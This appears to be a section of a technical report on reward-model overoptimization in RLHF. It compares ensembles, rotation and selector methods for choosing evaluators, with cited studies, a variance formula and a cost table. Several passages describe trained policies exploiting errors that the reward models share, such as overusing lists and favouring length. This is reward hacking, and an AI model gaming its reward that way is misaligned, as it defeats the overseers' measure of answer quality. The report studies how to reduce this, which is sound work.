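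Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested cautious ways of combining reward models' scores, such as using the lowest score any model gives an answer. These methods almost eliminated overoptimization when they were used to choose the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it.

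Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more guarded in *Helping or Herding?* They found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared, for instance by overusing lists.

A simple formula explains the limit. Suppose each of $K$ models makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

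$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging four models with a correlation of 0.5 removes 37.5% of the variance, and averaging an unlimited number would remove only half. An ensemble of four length evaluators would still favour long answers.

Recent evidence suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Those models were answering questions, not scoring answers, but reward models are usually built from language models. Lamparth and colleagues' 2026 results also suggest shared errors, since all five of their reward models favoured longer answers on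 GSM8K even after a length correction.

Simple averaging can also fail because reward models use different scales. If one model's scores differ by 10 points between answers and those of three other models differ by 1, the first model's scores will determine almost every comparison. This may be why averaging did worse than random choice for Feng and colleagues and on LASeR's reasoning sets. A majority vote avoids the scale problem, but in Wu and Lu's replay test it labelled fewer pairs correctly than their strongest single model.

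### The alternatives compared

The table assumes four evaluators that take equal compute and a batch of 480 responses, as in LASeR. The last row includes the 5% sample that all four evaluators score.

| Method | Scores per batch | Other costs | Exposure to drift | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed evaluator | 480 | Choosing it beforehand | No timing bias, but its accuracy may fall as the policy changes | Easiest: one version to retest |
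| Random rotation | 480 | Possibly a longer run | Common drift cancels on average | Easy: fixed odds, a seed and a log |
| Ensemble | 1,920 | Putting scores on a common scale | No timing bias, but shared errors remain | Easy: every evaluator scores every answer |
| Frozen selector | 480 | An earlier run or labelled data | Scores don't affect choices, but what it learned may go out of date | Moderate: the saved rule and its inputs |
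| Adaptive selector with protected shares | 552 | Trusted labels and full records | Reduced, but carryover remains | Hardest: the rule changes throughout |

A fixed evaluator is the best choice when one model is strong on almost every kind of prompt, as in Wu and Lu's pool, where a fixed evaluator beat LASeR on every benchmark. The team should check its accuracy on the policy's own outputs before training and at intervals afterwards.

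Random rotation, the counterpart of equal randomization in trials, suits a team that has several evaluators of similar quality and wants to compare them fairly. The team could add planned checks like those Thall and colleagues favour, such as testing every evaluator on trusted labels after each 100 batches and dropping any that has fallen clearly behind. LASeR's results on chat suggest that rotation works badly when prompts vary widely and some evaluators suit only a few of them. Rotation can also take longer to converge, as it did on LASeR's reasoning sets, which would cancel its savings in compute.

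If scoring takes much less compute than generating answers and updating the policy, an ensemble is worth its extra compute, provided its members make different mistakes. The team can test this beforehand by checking how often the models are wrong on the same labelled pairs. An ensemble is also attractive when a policy that exploits its reward would do serious harm, because combining the models' scores conservatively can withhold reward from answers they disagree on.

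A frozen selector makes more sense when different evaluators suit different prompts and the new run resembles the data the selector was trained on. The case is weaker for a new pool of evaluators, because the team must first pay for a run or labels to train the selector. That expense is easier to justify if the team will train several policies with the same pool.

Adaptive selection with protected shares is most promising for long training runs in which the evaluators' relative accuracy is likely to change in ways that earlier data can't predict. The team also needs enough trusted labels to detect the change, because the training loss doesn't show it. If a trial run with the selector frozen produces an equally good policy, the frozen selector is the better choice because it is simpler.
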